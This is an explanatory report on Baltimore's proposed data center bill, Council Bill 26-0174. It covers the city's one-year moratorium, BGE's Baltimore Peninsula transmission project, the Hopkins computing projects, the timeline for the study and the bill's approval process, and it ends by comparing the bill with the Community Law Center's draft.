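# The dispute over Baltimore's data center bill (Council Bill 26-0174)

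## What data centers are and how the dispute in Baltimore began

Council Bill 26-0174 is a proposed law in Baltimore, Maryland, that would require anyone who wants to build a data center in the city to get the City Council's approval. The application would include a health equity assessment, a study of how the project would affect residents' health and which groups would bear the effects. Councilmember Phylicia Porter, the sponsor, says the bill would protect neighborhoods once the city's one-year pause on large data centers ends. Many residents think it would let data centers in, and they want a ban instead. *Baltimore residents push back on proposed data center bill* (CBS News, 2026) and *Baltimore residents fight City Council over controversial data center bill* (Alvarez, 2026) covered their campaign in September 2026. The Council was still considering the new rules on September 25, according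 to *What we learned this week about Baltimore's plans for data centers* (Opilo, 2026).

### Data centers and the megawatt

A data center is a building, or part of one, that houses computers for storing, processing and distributing data for users elsewhere. These computers store bank records, email and streamed video, among other things. They run day and night and turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so the building needs heavy cooling equipment. It also needs backup generators for power cuts.

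Artificial intelligence has raised demand for data centers because it requires so much computation. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialized chips running together for weeks or months, and answering each question from a user takes more computation. These chips draw far more power than the processors in an ordinary office server. Major cloud and AI companies typically run or rent the largest facilities, called hyperscale data centers, which can need hundreds of megawatts. The Banner, a Baltimore news organization, links the spread of these "giant computer warehouses" to the wider use of AI.

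A megawatt (MW) is a unit of power, the rate at which a machine or building uses electricity. One megawatt is a million watts, about what a thousand microwave ovens draw running at once. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a building that draws 1 MW for an hour uses one megawatt-hour.

*Trying to get in front of an issue that's dogged him* (Shen, 2026) quotes the city's pause as applying to facilities "capable of using 10 megawatts or more of electricity." The smallest facility covered would use 87,600 megawatt-hours a year if it drew 10 MW continuously (10 MW × 8,760 hours). A household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, a round figure near the Maryland average, uses 12 megawatt-hours a year, so the facility would use as much electricity as 7,300 homes. Few facilities run at full capacity all year, and at an average of 80 percent of capacity the figure falls to 5,840 homes.

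### How a zoning bill becomes law

Porter's bill is a zoning bill. In Baltimore, a Council member introduces a zoning bill at a Council meeting, and the Planning Commission reviews it and sends the Council a nonbinding recommendation. The Council's Land Use and Transportation Committee then takes testimony, makes any amendments and votes on whether to send the bill to the full Council. If the Council passes it, the mayor can sign or veto it.

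Residents can speak during the process, but officials don't have to follow their wishes. In September 2026 the committee voted 5–0 to advance Councilman Ryan Dorsey's zoning plan for Harford Road, in Northeast Baltimore, after many speakers denounced it (Shen 2026, *Despite residents turning out in force to oppose it, Dorsey's committee advances*). Opponents had earlier won in court, where a judge threw out a previous version of the plan because property owners had not received notice of it.

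Zeke Cohen, a Democrat, presides over the Council and sponsored the one-year pause. Porter represents South Baltimore, where fears of a data center have been concentrated. If the Council passes the bill, it goes to Mayor Brandon Scott for his signature. BGE (Baltimore Gas and Electric), a subsidiary of the utility company Exelon, delivers electricity and gas in the Baltimore area and sends out the utility bills behind much of the anger.

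### The Hopkins institute

The argument over data centers in the city started with a university building. Johns Hopkins University is putting up a Data Science and AI Institute on nearly ten acres at the southwest side of its campus, at Remington Avenue and Wyman Park Drive. Neighbors objected first to the loss of city-owned street trees. They protested for months, and about 1,800 people signed a petition against the project. Some also feared that the site would one day become a data center. (The 1,800 signatures are a measure of opposition to the project as a whole, trees included, so they say little about how many people held that particular fear.)

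Hopkins has repeatedly denied it. The university says the two four-story buildings will hold 500,000 square feet of offices, labs and classrooms. In December 2025 it asked the Board of Estimates, which approves city spending and contracts, for permission to make stormwater improvements, close off Wyman Park Drive and cut down the trees. Cohen, who was chairing, had the university's representatives repeat their promise never to turn the institute into a data center, and the board then approved the request.

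The neighbors' better point is about enforcement, since Hopkins's promise was only verbal. In late March 2026, Hillary Gonzalez of the group Sacred Parks and Waterways told Shen that her group was still waiting for Cohen to get it in writing. Some residents also questioned Cohen's new vow to protect them from data centers, because the board had approved the university's request while he was chair. In December he had spoken warmly of what AI would do for the city, but by March he was warning about electric rates and pollution in neighborhoods that had already had too much of it.

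The Hopkins fight also produced the first draft of a zoning law for data centers. The Community Law Center, a nonprofit that gives the neighbors legal support, had been working on it with Councilwoman Odette Ramos since December. The draft would allow data centers only in industrial and office-industrial zones, and only with the approval of the Board of Municipal and Zoning Appeals. It called for standards on setbacks, noise, vibration, generators and fuel storage, among other things. It also covered "accessory" data centers, which are no larger than 1 MW and serve another use on the same site, and confined them to one type of educational zone. The draft could therefore apply to a university server room far too small for Cohen's pause, which begins at 10 MW. The Law Center also supported the pause, but its attorney Christina Schoppert Devereux saw no value in "studying" the subject for another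 year when a draft was ready.

### The Baltimore Peninsula transmission project

Meanwhile, residents were angry about their utility bills. Pryce reports in *Baltimore considers data center freeze as residents face surging BGE bills* that residents described bills of more than $1,000 at a Council hearing on BGE's rising charges. Instead of attending, BGE spoke to the press beforehand. Data centers are only one suspected cause of the increase, but one BGE project led the public to link them to rising bills.

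Baltimore Peninsula is a former industrial site in South Baltimore that was called Port Covington until 2023. In 2016 Kevin Plank, the founder of the sportswear company Under Armour, planned a "mini-city" there, with about 14 million square feet of new buildings and a headquarters for 10,000 employees. BGE based its electrical plans on that proposal. Ten years later developers had built about a tenth of the planned space, and half of the finished shop and office space was empty. Under Armour's new headquarters has room for 1,500 people. These figures come from a February 2026 petition that the Office of People's Counsel (2026), the state's advocate for utility customers, filed with the Public Service Commission, Maryland's utility regulator. By then Plank had stepped back from further development, and an Arkansas lender, Bank OZK, controlled the empty land.

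BGE had not scaled down its plans to build a new substation on the peninsula and run four underground high-voltage circuits to it, two from its Westport substation and two from Greene Street, near downtown. The Banner reported that the route from downtown would have meant digging up narrow residential streets in Otterbein and Ridgely's Delight. BGE had estimated the cost of this transmission work at $105 million in 2019 and raised the estimate to $407 million in 2022. Substations and other local equipment would add at least $130 million, bringing the total to at least $537 million. The People's Counsel estimated that customers would pay at least $2 billion over the coming decades, because their rates cover the utility's profit and taxes as well as construction.

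Almost no one was responsible for judging whether the lines were necessary. The Public Service Commission licensed overhead transmission lines but not underground ones. PJM, which operates the regional grid, checks only that a local project like this will not harm the grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can hear a challenge to the cost only after the utility has finished building, and it starts by presuming that the spending was prudent. BGE had nonetheless told the public that the state commission reviewed and approved the project, a claim the Office of People's Counsel called incorrect.

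In slides published as PJM's *BGE Supplemental Cost Update* (2026), BGE said the power was for new customer load on the peninsula, which it put at 392 MW in total, or 225 MW "diversified." Engineers normally use that word for an estimate that accounts for customers reaching their peak demand at different times. Even 225 MW is more than twenty times the threshold for Baltimore's pause. BGE attributed the figures to a developer it did not name. The peninsula's lead developer had already left by then.

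In 2025, MaryAnne Gilmartin, who had run that development firm, told the trade publication Bisnow that the site was "getting a lot of data center interest" because it had land and access to power. Hardly anyone noticed for months. Then Bobby LaPin, a small-business owner challenging state Senate President Bill Ferguson in the June 2026 Democratic primary, made a video about the possibility of a data center there, and it drew more than 160,000 views. By late March, members of the City Council were voicing the same worry, according to CBS News' *Proposed bill in Baltimore would pause data center development in the city*.

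The transmission lines are unlikely to have begun as a data center project, because BGE started planning for the peninsula around 2016 and took the project to PJM in 2019, well before the rush to build for AI. It is more plausible that a data center came into consideration later. When the expected offices did not come, a data center was an obvious candidate for the spare capacity, and BGE had not published a list of customers that would rule one out. But this is an inference from a stalled development and one developer's remark, and nobody has documented an agreement between BGE and a data center company for the site.

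BGE's defense was that South Baltimore needed the work regardless of what happened on the peninsula. At a state Senate hearing, covered in WCBM's *MD Senate holds oversight hearing, questioning BGE's Baltimore Peninsula project*, the company cited equipment from the 1950s, an oil-filled line it wanted to retire, and critical customers including a hospital and the Fort McHenry Tunnel. Old equipment is a good reason to rebuild, but this explanation fits poorly with what BGE told PJM, where the stated problem was new demand, and it does not explain the project's size. David Lapp, who heads the Office of People's Counsel, said BGE had provided no evidence of growing demand on the peninsula.

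In March 2026 BGE paused design and engineering on the transmission lines and the Port Covington substation. The Banner reported that BGE spokesman Nick Alexopulos called the pause temporary and said the underlying reliability needs had not changed. On March 30 two BGE representatives met about two dozen residents in a church basement in the Riverside neighborhood. According to The Banner's *Is it six months?*, they could not say when the pause would end but said BGE intended to go ahead eventually. They also named the electrification of the Port of Baltimore and the redevelopment of Harborplace as other sources of future demand.

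### Two attempts to close off the peninsula

Two politicians tried to keep data centers off the site by law, both by using the way the city had financed the development. In tax increment financing, a city issues bonds to fund roads, sewers and other works in a district, then repays them with the extra property tax it collects as property there gains value. If the taxable value of a district's property rises from $100 million to $150 million, the tax on the additional $50 million goes toward the bonds. In 2016 Baltimore approved $660 million of such bonds for Plank's project, which The Banner called an unprecedented sum.

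Councilmember Zac Blanchard proposed a city law that would block data centers in any tax increment financing district. Pryce reported it as pending before the Council in late March 2026, and no later record of it was found up to September.

Ferguson, whose district includes the peninsula, went through the state legislature, introducing Senate Bill 1000 on February 23, 2026. The bill's text, the Maryland General Assembly's *Certificates of Public Convenience and Necessity and Construction of Data Centers* (2026), had two main provisions. One would have required the same state approval for underground transmission lines as for overhead ones. The other would have banned data center construction in any Baltimore development district where tax increments were still repaying bonds. The bill's definition of a data center started at 5 MW, half the city's threshold, but covered only facilities with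 a load factor (average use as a share of peak use) above 80 percent. The ban exempted a city-wide affordable housing district that Baltimore had set up in 2024. Without that exemption, a bill aimed at one stretch of South Baltimore might have applied in neighborhoods across the city.

The Maryland General Assembly's record of the separate bill shows only a first reading and a referral to the Senate Rules Committee. Its substance survived in a much larger energy package, the Maryland General Assembly's *Utility RELIEF (Reducing Energy Load Inflation for Everyday Families) Act* (2026). Governor Wes Moore signed the act on May 12, 2026, and it took effect immediately. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026) on the Senate's version lists both the ban in Baltimore's bond-repaying districts and the new oversight of underground lines. *Every Single Thing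 in Maryland's Utility RELIEF Act of 2026* (DeMarco, 2026), a line-by-line review of the final law, confirms that it prohibits a data center at Baltimore Peninsula.

By mid-May, opponents of data centers had won on the site that worried people most. But the ban is narrower than some coverage suggested. It applies only in districts with outstanding bonds, though CBS News described the package in March as one that would block data centers "in the city." As Ferguson's bill is worded, the ban would lapse in any district once the city had paid off the debt.

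### Had anyone proposed one?

No developer had publicly proposed a large commercial data center inside the city limits when the Council took up the subject in March 2026. In January, Maryland Matters' *In 2026, more data center regulations could be coming in Maryland* (2026) listed Maryland proposals only at sites outside the city: a vacant Social Security building in Baltimore County, a former power plant in Montgomery County, an old mall site in Prince George's County and a campus long under development in Frederick County. The Banner named the peninsula as the "most likely target" in Baltimore but identified no project there. In July, it reported that the land was still unsold and that Bank OZK was considering splitting it among several buyers. The closest case within the city is Johns Hopkins's computing expansion at its Bayview campus, which the petition *Stop The Hopkins Bayview Data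 Center* opposes as a data center.

Nobody had applied to put up the building that residents were fighting, so some of the alarm looks premature. But city law did not ban data centers at the time, and CBS News' *Baltimore moves closer to pausing data center construction in the city* reported that officials wanted to finish their research before anyone built one. Rules are much easier to write before an applicant has spent money.

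On March 23, 2026, Cohen introduced the one-year moratorium. Porter, who later sponsored the bill now in dispute, joined Blanchard in calling for an informational hearing. At the hearing, five city agencies (Planning, Law, Finance, Health and Public Works) would explain what they knew about data centers and how the city might manage their growth.

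## The one-year moratorium and the case for finishing the study first

The informational hearing Porter and Blanchard had requested took place on May 6, 2026. According to Govly's *City Council Hearing* (2026), a summary of the session, witnesses discussed jobs and tax revenue, with Frederick County's data centers as a model, as well as water use, noise and pollution from diesel generators. The next day, the Council's Land Use and Transportation Committee took up Cohen's moratorium, Council Bill 26-0158. Opponents of Porter's bill rely heavily on this earlier law. They argue that the city has a year's pause and has ordered a study, so it should read the study before writing permanent rules, but the strength of that argument depends a lot on dates.

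### What the moratorium prohibits

The moratorium changes the city's zoning code, which lists the land uses that each district allows, allows with special approval, or prohibits. According to the Council's March 23 agenda, reproduced in tldrgov's *Baltimore City Council* (2026), the bill's purpose is to make a data center "a prohibited use Citywide." While the moratorium lasts, developers cannot apply to build one in any district.

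A building counts as a data center if all or part of it is used for the remote storage, processing and distribution of data, and if the building is "capable of using" 10 MW or more. The law covers a building equipped for 12 MW even if the owner runs it at 6 MW, so a developer can't avoid the law by promising to use less power.

Baltimore Fishbowl (2026) and Food & Water Watch's *Baltimore City Council Passes One-Year Data Center Moratorium* (2026) both wrongly described the limit as 10 megawatts of power "annually." A megawatt is already a rate of energy use, so "annually" makes no sense here. A reader who took the limit to mean 10 megawatt-hours a year would think it was lower than a single household's annual use, which is about 12 megawatt-hours.

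The moratorium does not apply to data centers smaller than 10 MW, an exemption that benefits Johns Hopkins. On May 6 the Maryland Board of Public Works approved $9.04 million in state money for a 25,000-square-foot data center at the university's Bayview campus. The building is part of a $192 million expansion of research computing, according to the Miami Herald's *Johns Hopkins advances $192M data center as Baltimore debates moratorium*. Particle.news' *Baltimore Council Panel Advances One-Year Moratorium on Large Data Centers*, a news aggregator summary, puts the project below the threshold, so the moratorium did not stop the only data center project known to be going ahead in the city.

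On May 7, the committee also discussed excluding places such as hospitals and research institutions, according to Govly's *City Council Hearing* (2026). If the final exclusion covers universities, Hopkins could legally exceed 10 MW, and the moratorium would not help the neighbors who distrust Hopkins's verbal promise about the Data Science and AI Institute.

### The request for a higher threshold

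The Baltimore Development Corporation, the city's economic development agency, wanted to raise the threshold from 10 MW to 25 MW. Tom Whelley, speaking for the agency, said it agreed with the policy but worried that the bill might accidentally cover other developments that needed 10 MW or more. He said the change would also match the state level. Cohen answered that an amendment had already resolved the concern: "if it's not a data center, then it's not prohibited." WCBM's *Baltimore City Council considers data center moratorium* reported the exchange.

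Cohen had the better argument. A factory that draws 15 MW fails the first test because it doesn't store or process data for remote users, so its power use is irrelevant. A higher threshold would have done little for the factory, but it would have allowed data centers between 10 and 25 MW. A facility drawing just under 25 MW around the clock would use nearly 219,000 megawatt-hours a year, about as much as 18,000 homes. Whelley's concern is stronger for mixed buildings, such as a laboratory with a large computing floor, though an exclusion for research institutions would cover many of those. Ferguson's bill on Baltimore Peninsula was also a state measure, and its definition started at 5 MW.

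### The sunset clause and the vote

The committee heard about two hours of testimony on May 7. Environmental and faith groups warned about power bills, water and health. Business groups warned the city not to slow future investment, according to WMAR's *Baltimore City Council committee advances bill to pause new data center development*. The committee then approved amendments that required a study and community input and added a sunset clause, which ends the law automatically after one year. It also delayed the start of the moratorium by 30 days to leave time to plan enforcement.

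Mark Parker and one other Council member opposed the hard deadline. Particle.news gives no reasons, but the likely objection is easy to reconstruct. Without an expiry date, the prohibition would stay in place until a majority of the Council voted to lift it. With one, the prohibition disappears if the Council does nothing, so the people who want to keep data centers out have to win another vote. The deadline does have something in its favor, since a study with no end date can drift for years. (The bill had provided for the "termination of certain provisions" since March, so the amendment may have firmed up an expiry that was already there. The phrase also suggests that some parts, perhaps the definition, could outlast the ban.)

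The full Council passed the bill on Monday, May 11, four days after the committee vote and seven weeks after Cohen introduced it. A bill normally gets its second and third readings at different meetings, and the March agenda notes that doing both on the same day takes 12 votes. Several bills passed that way on May 11, according to Govly's *City Council Meeting* (2026), and the moratorium was probably one of them.

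### When the moratorium ends

The best evidence that Mayor Scott signed the bill is a May 13 press statement in which the NAACP (2026) credited its research with guiding his decision to "sign off on the bold move." The statement also dates the Council's vote to May 13, two days late, so its dates aren't fully reliable. Alvarez described the moratorium as in force on September 23. No official record of the signing date, the effective date or the last day of the moratorium had surfaced by December 5, 2026.

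The moratorium's end date is therefore an estimate. If Scott signed the bill on May 13, the 30-day delay means it took effect around June 12, 2026. WCBM's *Baltimore City Council introduces one-year moratorium on data centers* described the original bill as prohibiting data centers for one year after enactment, in which case the moratorium would end around May 13, 2027. If the year runs from the day the law took effect, it would end around June 12, 2027.

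The June date looks more likely because of the study's deadline. The law allows nine months for the study, and WMAR's *Debate over data centers returns to Baltimore City as neighbors oppose legislation* gives the due date as March 2027. That fits a mid-June start, since nine months from mid-May would be February. This assumes that the Council started the moratorium and the study period on the same day, which is plausible but not certain.

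### The study

The city's Department of Planning is responsible for the study, according to CCAN Action Fund's *Data Center Moratorium Bill Passes Baltimore City Council*. The study must cover the effects of new data centers on energy infrastructure, utility customers, the economy, the environment and public health. On August 27 the Planning Commission, which declined to support Porter's bill, agreed with her that the study should include a health equity assessment. That is the latest public update on the study. No findings had appeared by December 5, with about three months left.

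Baltimore's planners can draw on a study of data centers that the state ordered from its environment department, its energy administration and the University of Maryland's business school. A fiscal analysis from the Maryland General Assembly put the study's cost at up to $502,000 and assumed that the three would finish by June 30, 2026, in time for a final report on September 1. If the state kept to that schedule, the planners will have the findings six months before their own report is due. The city will still have to work out for itself which substations have the capacity for a large customer and which neighborhoods near industrial land already have the worst air.

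### Whether a zoning law could pass in time

The study is due shortly before the moratorium ends, and the Council would have to act in between. The time available depends on when in March the report arrives and how the city counts the moratorium's one year.

| Moratorium ends | Time left if the study arrives March 12 | Time left if it arrives March 31 |
|---|---|---|
| About May 13, 2027 | 62 days | 43 days |
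| About June 12, 2027 | 92 days | 73 days |

The moratorium bill took 49 days from introduction to passage. At that speed, a new law would fit in three of the four cases, though only barely in one. But the moratorium was a simple measure that the Council president backed, and ordinary zoning bills move much more slowly. The Council's agenda for March 23, 2026 listed final votes on several that had been introduced in 2025, so each had taken at least 82 days and probably much longer. One of them only allowed a single house on Reisterstown Road to be converted into three apartments. A data center law, with standards for noise, generators and water and a crowd at every hearing, is unlikely to move faster unless the Council treats it as urgent.

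The Council can ease the time pressure. If Porter's bill is still pending in the spring, members could amend it to fit the findings rather than start again, since it has already gone through the Planning Commission and a committee hearing. They could also extend the moratorium. Baltimore County's council extended its own by a year on September 22, according to *5 things to know about data centers in Baltimore County* (Bansil, 2026). But an extension is also a law and needs its own votes. If it took as long to pass as the original, a Council member would have to introduce it by about March 25 to be safe against a mid-May expiry, which might be before anyone had read the study.

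The Council can therefore wait for the study, but only if it prepares for the spring without waiting for the report. If it starts drafting only after the report arrives, the moratorium could easily expire first.

### The case for waiting

Cohen made the original argument for a pause. At the March press conference he said the city was still trying to understand the technology, its cost and its effects on health and the environment. He was worried about pollution because redlining and disinvestment, he said, had left majority-Black neighborhoods with worse air, more asthma and fewer trees than white ones, Pryce reported. When Shen asked about the Community Law Center's zoning draft, Cohen wouldn't take a position and said he wanted to start with the one-year pause.

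Residents extended this reasoning to argue against Porter's bill. If the city doesn't yet know how much noise, exhaust or demand for power a data center would bring to a particular neighborhood, it has no good basis for choosing the standards an applicant must meet. If the Council sets them now, it may have to reconsider them in the spring. Raychel Gadson, a resident who testified on May 7, said the city should look "really comprehensively" at the effects before allowing more projects. In August, Hillary Gonzalez asked officials to allow time for the study and "to really think this through."

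Passing a law before the study is finished would also settle much of what residents expected to be consulted about, because the Council made community input part of the study. Residents could still comment on individual projects, but by then the city would have decided that it was willing to approve data centers.

The most important point for people who want a ban is that the study might find no acceptable way to have data centers in the city. Jomar Lloyd, an organizer for Food & Water Watch, called the study a chance to determine "if — not how — data centers can coexist with the needs of Baltimoreans." Porter's bill mostly addresses how, and a council that had already set up an approval process would find it harder, at least politically, to reject all data centers.

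It isn't clear that Cohen, the moratorium's sponsor, ever saw the study as a step toward a ban. He told CBS News that the amended bill committed the city in writing to "study the impacts and develop standards during that one year." Developing standards suggests that the city intends to allow data centers in some form. At the May hearing he talked about "thoughtful guardrails" and about Baltimore becoming a national leader in protecting residents from the harms. But he also said the city would stay out of a "race to the bottom" until someone showed how it could clearly win from the technology. That leaves room for a ban, and the study's list of subjects doesn't rule one out. Still, residents who expect the planners to recommend a ban may be disappointed. A report on costs and benefits can describe how large the harms are and who would bear them, but the Council will have to decide how much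 harm is too much.

The city also loses no protection by leaving the permanent rules until spring, because no developer can get a large data center approved while the moratorium holds. Porter disagrees and thinks waiting is riskier, because the federal government could challenge the moratorium.

### The Community Law Center's reply

Devereux, the Community Law Center's attorney, objected to another year of study. She wrote to Ramos and others in March that the group had already consulted experts, followed guidelines from the Southern Environmental Law Center and borrowed wording from other Maryland jurisdictions. She called data center zoning an urgent matter of public health and wanted the Council to debate an actual text, "not wait until corporations take advantage of our communities."

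This is a good answer on the technical rules. Diesel generators are as loud in Baltimore as in Frederick County, and nine months of local research probably won't improve much on a setback or noise limit that other places have already worked out. A public draft also gives residents something specific to debate. The answer is weaker on whether to allow data centers at all. The Law Center's choice of industrial zones depends on local facts that other counties' laws can't supply, such as who lives beside those zones and how polluted their air already is.

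Devereux was also writing before the moratorium passed, when a developer could still have applied. The moratorium removed most of that danger for a year, so the strongest reason to hurry won't return until the spring of 2027. Even if the study is finished by then, the rules may not be ready. A Prince George's County task force delivered its recommendations on data centers in November 2025, including zoning to keep them away from neighborhoods. The following July, the county was voting on a moratorium (Spotlight PA, 2026).

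## What Council Bill 26-0174 would do and why its sponsor wants it

Porter almost certainly introduced 26-0174 on April 27, 2026, five weeks after Cohen introduced the moratorium and two weeks before the Council passed it. The Council agenda for April 6, which tldrgov reproduces, lists new bills up to 26-0172 and sets the next meeting for April 27. A summary of that meeting, Govly's *City Council Meeting; April 27, 2026* (2026), mentions "health equity assessments for data centers" among the bills the Council dealt with.

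No copy of the bill's text, the planning staff's report or the city agencies' letters had turned up by December 5, 2026, so the details here come from news reports and Porter's description. These sources agree that a data center project would need conditional use approval, that the application would include a health equity assessment, that the public could comment, and that the City Council would vote. They don't give the smallest facility the bill covers, the zones where the Council could approve one, or any limits on noise, generators or setbacks (the distance between a building and its property line). They also name no sponsor besides Porter.

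Those gaps make the bill hard to judge. If Porter reused the moratorium's definition, the bill would cover only data centers of 10 MW or more, and the Council would not vote on a 9 MW one. The zones matter even more. If the bill allows data centers only in industrial districts, a company that wanted to build among rowhouses would first have to get the land rezoned. If it makes them a conditional use everywhere, the Council's vote would be the main protection for those blocks.

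### Approval by ordinance

A zoning code permits some land uses outright, prohibits others, and allows conditional uses only after a case-by-case review against stated standards. In Baltimore, the zoning board decides on some conditional uses, and the Council decides on others by passing an ordinance, a city law, for the particular property. Porter told the Planning Commission on August 27 that the bill provides for "conditional use by ordinance," so the Council would decide. CBS News describes the approval in Porter's bill as a "conditional use permit," which could suggest that a city office would issue it.

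The Council regularly passes ordinances like this, often for small things. On April 1, 2026, the mayor signed one allowing live entertainment at 1421 Ridgely Street. Its summary in the April 6 agenda identifies the property by block and lot number, refers to a map marking the site, and permits the use "subject to certain conditions." A data center ordinance would presumably take the same form. The conditions could be important, since the Council might, for example, limit when the owner can test diesel generators or require a wall to reduce the noise.

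In Montgomery County, Maryland, unelected officials make this decision. The county's Office of Zoning and Administrative Hearings approves or denies conditional use applications, according to the Montgomery County Office of Legislative Oversight's *RESJ Impact Statement Zoning Text Amendment 26-01* (2026). (RESJ stands for racial equity and social justice.) Porter says her bill offers "accountable decision-making," and a Council vote does have that advantage, because residents can vote out a Council member who approves a data center they oppose, which they can't do with a hearing examiner. But a developer can lobby a Council member in ways that would be improper with an examiner.

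### A 50 MW project, step by step

Suppose a company wants to build a 50 MW data center in Baltimore in 2028, after the moratorium has ended and with Porter's bill in force. At full capacity, the data center would use 438,000 megawatt-hours a year, the same amount as 36,500 homes. If the city follows its usual procedure for zoning ordinances, the project would go through these steps.

The company first needs a site in a zoning district where the bill makes data centers a conditional use. State law would probably still rule out Baltimore Peninsula, and the City Council cannot change that.

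The company then prepares an application that includes the health equity assessment. The city could presumably refuse to process an application without the assessment, but that would delay the project only until the company supplied it.

Next, a Council member has to introduce an ordinance for the project. No member is obliged to, so the project could end there without a hearing. City councils often defer to the member whose district would contain a project. If Baltimore's Council did so, one member might keep a data center out of their district. But this deference would only be a custom, so another member could still introduce the ordinance.

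The Planning Commission then reviews the ordinance, but it can only advise. Porter's bill went on to the Council without the commission's support, and a data center ordinance could too.

The Land Use and Transportation Committee then hears testimony and can stop the project by voting it down or never scheduling a vote. Residents can argue against the project but cannot veto it.

If the committee approves, the full Council votes, and the company needs eight of the 15 members' votes. The mayor can then sign the ordinance or veto it. If the mayor signs, the company still needs building permits and a connection from BGE.

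This would probably take months. The Ridgely Street ordinance, a permit for live entertainment, has a 2025 bill number and became law on April 1, 2026, so it took at least three months.

Under the bill, only the Council and the mayor could refuse a data center. The assessment, the Planning Commission's review and the public testimony would give the Council information. Porter therefore exaggerated in telling the commission that the bill "blocks development at every step of the way" if a project doesn't align with the community. Eight Council members and the mayor could approve a data center that every neighbor opposed. The Council could also stop a project by not acting, subject to the limits that Maryland law puts on refusing a conditional use.

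### The health equity assessment

The assessment is the most unusual part of the bill, but news reports give few details about how it would work. Studies of this kind normally begin by looking at the ages and incomes of the people who live near a site, how many have asthma or heart disease, and how polluted their air already is. Researchers then estimate what the project would add, such as generator exhaust, noise and heat, and which groups would bear most of it.

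The last step distinguishes it from an ordinary environmental study. Suppose a data center's generators would raise air pollution by the same amount in two neighborhoods of 5,000 people each. In one, 400 residents (8 percent) have asthma, and in the other, 1,000 (20 percent) do. A study of air quality alone would find the same effect in both places. A health equity assessment would show that the exhaust would reach two and a half times as many people with asthma in the second neighborhood. It would also examine why the rate there was already so high, and whether the city had put other sources of pollution nearby.

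It isn't clear who would write the assessment. CBS News calls it "part of the permit application process," and developers normally commission and pay for the studies in their applications, so the developer would probably hire a consultant. That would save the city money, but a consultant who depends on developers for work has a reason to find small effects. The Council could reduce this problem by having the Health Department choose the consultant at the developer's expense, or by paying for an independent review. The bill may already include one of these measures, but none of the coverage mentions it.

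Montgomery County has its own staff do a related kind of analysis. The county council introduced a change to its data center zoning on January 20, 2026, and a week later the county's Office of Legislative Oversight published a racial equity and social justice statement on it, with maps of where data centers could go. Developers had no part in writing the statement. But it assesses a zoning rule, so it can't show how a particular 50 MW building would affect the people next door. Porter's assessment would apply to individual projects, which makes it potentially more useful to neighbors and also more open to influence from the applicant.

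If the planners include a health equity assessment in the city's study, as the Planning Commission wants, the city will have its own account by March 2027 of which neighborhoods are most at risk, whether or not Porter's bill passes. The Council could then check a developer's assessment against the city's figures for the same neighborhood.

The coverage also doesn't mention any assessment result that would automatically block a project. If the bill sets no such limit, the Council could read that a data center would make asthma worse and still approve the project. The assessment would still give members specific reasons to vote no or demand changes, and it would put the expected harm on the public record before they voted.

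### The hearing Porter asked for

Porter had asked the city for information about data centers before she proposed rules for them. On March 23 she and Blanchard introduced Resolution 26-0050R, which called for the May 6 informational hearing. A Baltimore Sun article carried by ArcaMax reported that the hearing would examine the possible economic benefits of data centers as well as the risks to neighborhoods, public health, infrastructure and energy demand. This suggests that Porter was interested from the start in regulating data centers and had not decided to keep them all out.

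According to the hearing agenda, tldrgov's *Public Health & Environment Committee* (2026), the committee wanted to know how a data center might affect the city's infrastructure, environment and community, what the best practices are for zoning and use standards, and which technologies could limit the harm to health and the environment. It invited the five city agencies and two state bodies, the Office of People's Counsel and the Public Service Commission.

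The only published account of what the agencies said is a short Govly summary without figures. Officials from Planning, Finance, Health and Public Works discussed regulation, taxes, public health and the strain on infrastructure. Speakers also raised the unequal burden on vulnerable communities and the need for open consultation with residents. The summary does not list the Law Department among the agencies that spoke, although the resolution required it to appear. If the department was absent or said little, the committee missed a chance to ask how much power the Council would have to refuse a project, a central question in the dispute over Porter's bill.

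Porter introduced her bill nine days before the agencies were due to explain which zoning rules work best. Introducing a bill early does no harm in itself, because committees can amend it. But without the bill's text, there is no way to tell whether she changed anything after the hearing, and critics were still calling the bill premature in August.

### Porter's case

Porter's main argument is that the moratorium will end. "The moratorium is not public policy," she told the commissioners, and she said the city was "fully unprotected at this point," according to WMAR. The second remark is wrong if she meant it literally, since nobody can get approval for a data center of 10 MW or more while the moratorium lasts. But she is right that the moratorium sets no rules for what happens after it ends, and she wants her bill to set those rules in advance. She also worries that the federal government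 could challenge the moratorium and end it early, a fear the commissioners did not share.

Porter also expects developers to keep coming, and told the commission that the data center industry and the growth of AI are "not going to stop." Baltimore Peninsula has already drawn some interest. If companies are going to apply, she would rather they face a health study, a public hearing and a Council vote than a zoning code that hardly mentions data centers. She denied that the bill invites them, saying it "does not greenlight data centers."

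This is a good argument for a permanent law, but it doesn't show that the law should be an approval process. A permanent ban would also be in place when developers came, and it would block all of their projects. Residents who want a ban can accept everything Porter says about the industry and still oppose her bill.

A better argument for the bill, which Porter doesn't make in the published coverage, is that each data center would need its own ordinance. If the Council were divided, distracted or slow, no project would be approved, which would help opponents. That is a large improvement over an expired moratorium, when Council inaction would help developers.

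The advantage is much smaller compared with a ban. Under a ban, a company that wanted to build a 50 MW data center would need an ordinance changing the law. Under Porter's bill, it would need an ordinance approving the project. Either ordinance would need eight Council votes and the mayor's signature. The main difference is that a member who votes to lift a ban has to defend letting data centers into the city, while a member who approves one project under an existing process can point to its conditions and the assessment in the file, so approval would feel more ordinary. Under the bill, residents would also have to organize again for every application, and a company with patience and money could try several sites.

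Porter's South Baltimore district includes Curtis Bay, where people live beside heavy industry and a coal export terminal. A rule that sends data centers to industrial land might spare most of the city but put them next to neighborhoods like this one. Assessing each project, as Porter proposes, could at least show the health effects on those neighborhoods before the vote, which neither the moratorium nor a simple zoning map would do. Porter said she would continue the fight to keep her communities "well served and protected." Residents who oppose the bill mostly accept that she means well, but they disagree with her about whether a process that can end in approval counts as protection.

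### The Community Law Center's draft

The zoning law that the Community Law Center drafted with Councilwoman Ramos would also set up an approval process, but it relies much more on fixed rules. Devereux, the center's attorney, described it to Shen in March. In the comparison of Porter's bill and the draft below, "unknown" marks details missing from the coverage of Porter's bill.

| | Porter's bill | Community Law Center draft |
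|---|---|---|
| Smallest facility covered | Unknown | No minimum; separate rules for accessory data centers up to 1 MW |
| Where data centers could go | Unknown | Industrial and Office Industrial Campus zones; accessory ones in EC-2 educational zones |
| Who approves a project | City Council, by ordinance | Board of Municipal and Zoning Appeals |
| Health equity assessment | Yes, with the application | None in Devereux's description |
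| Noise, setback and generator standards | Unknown | Yes |

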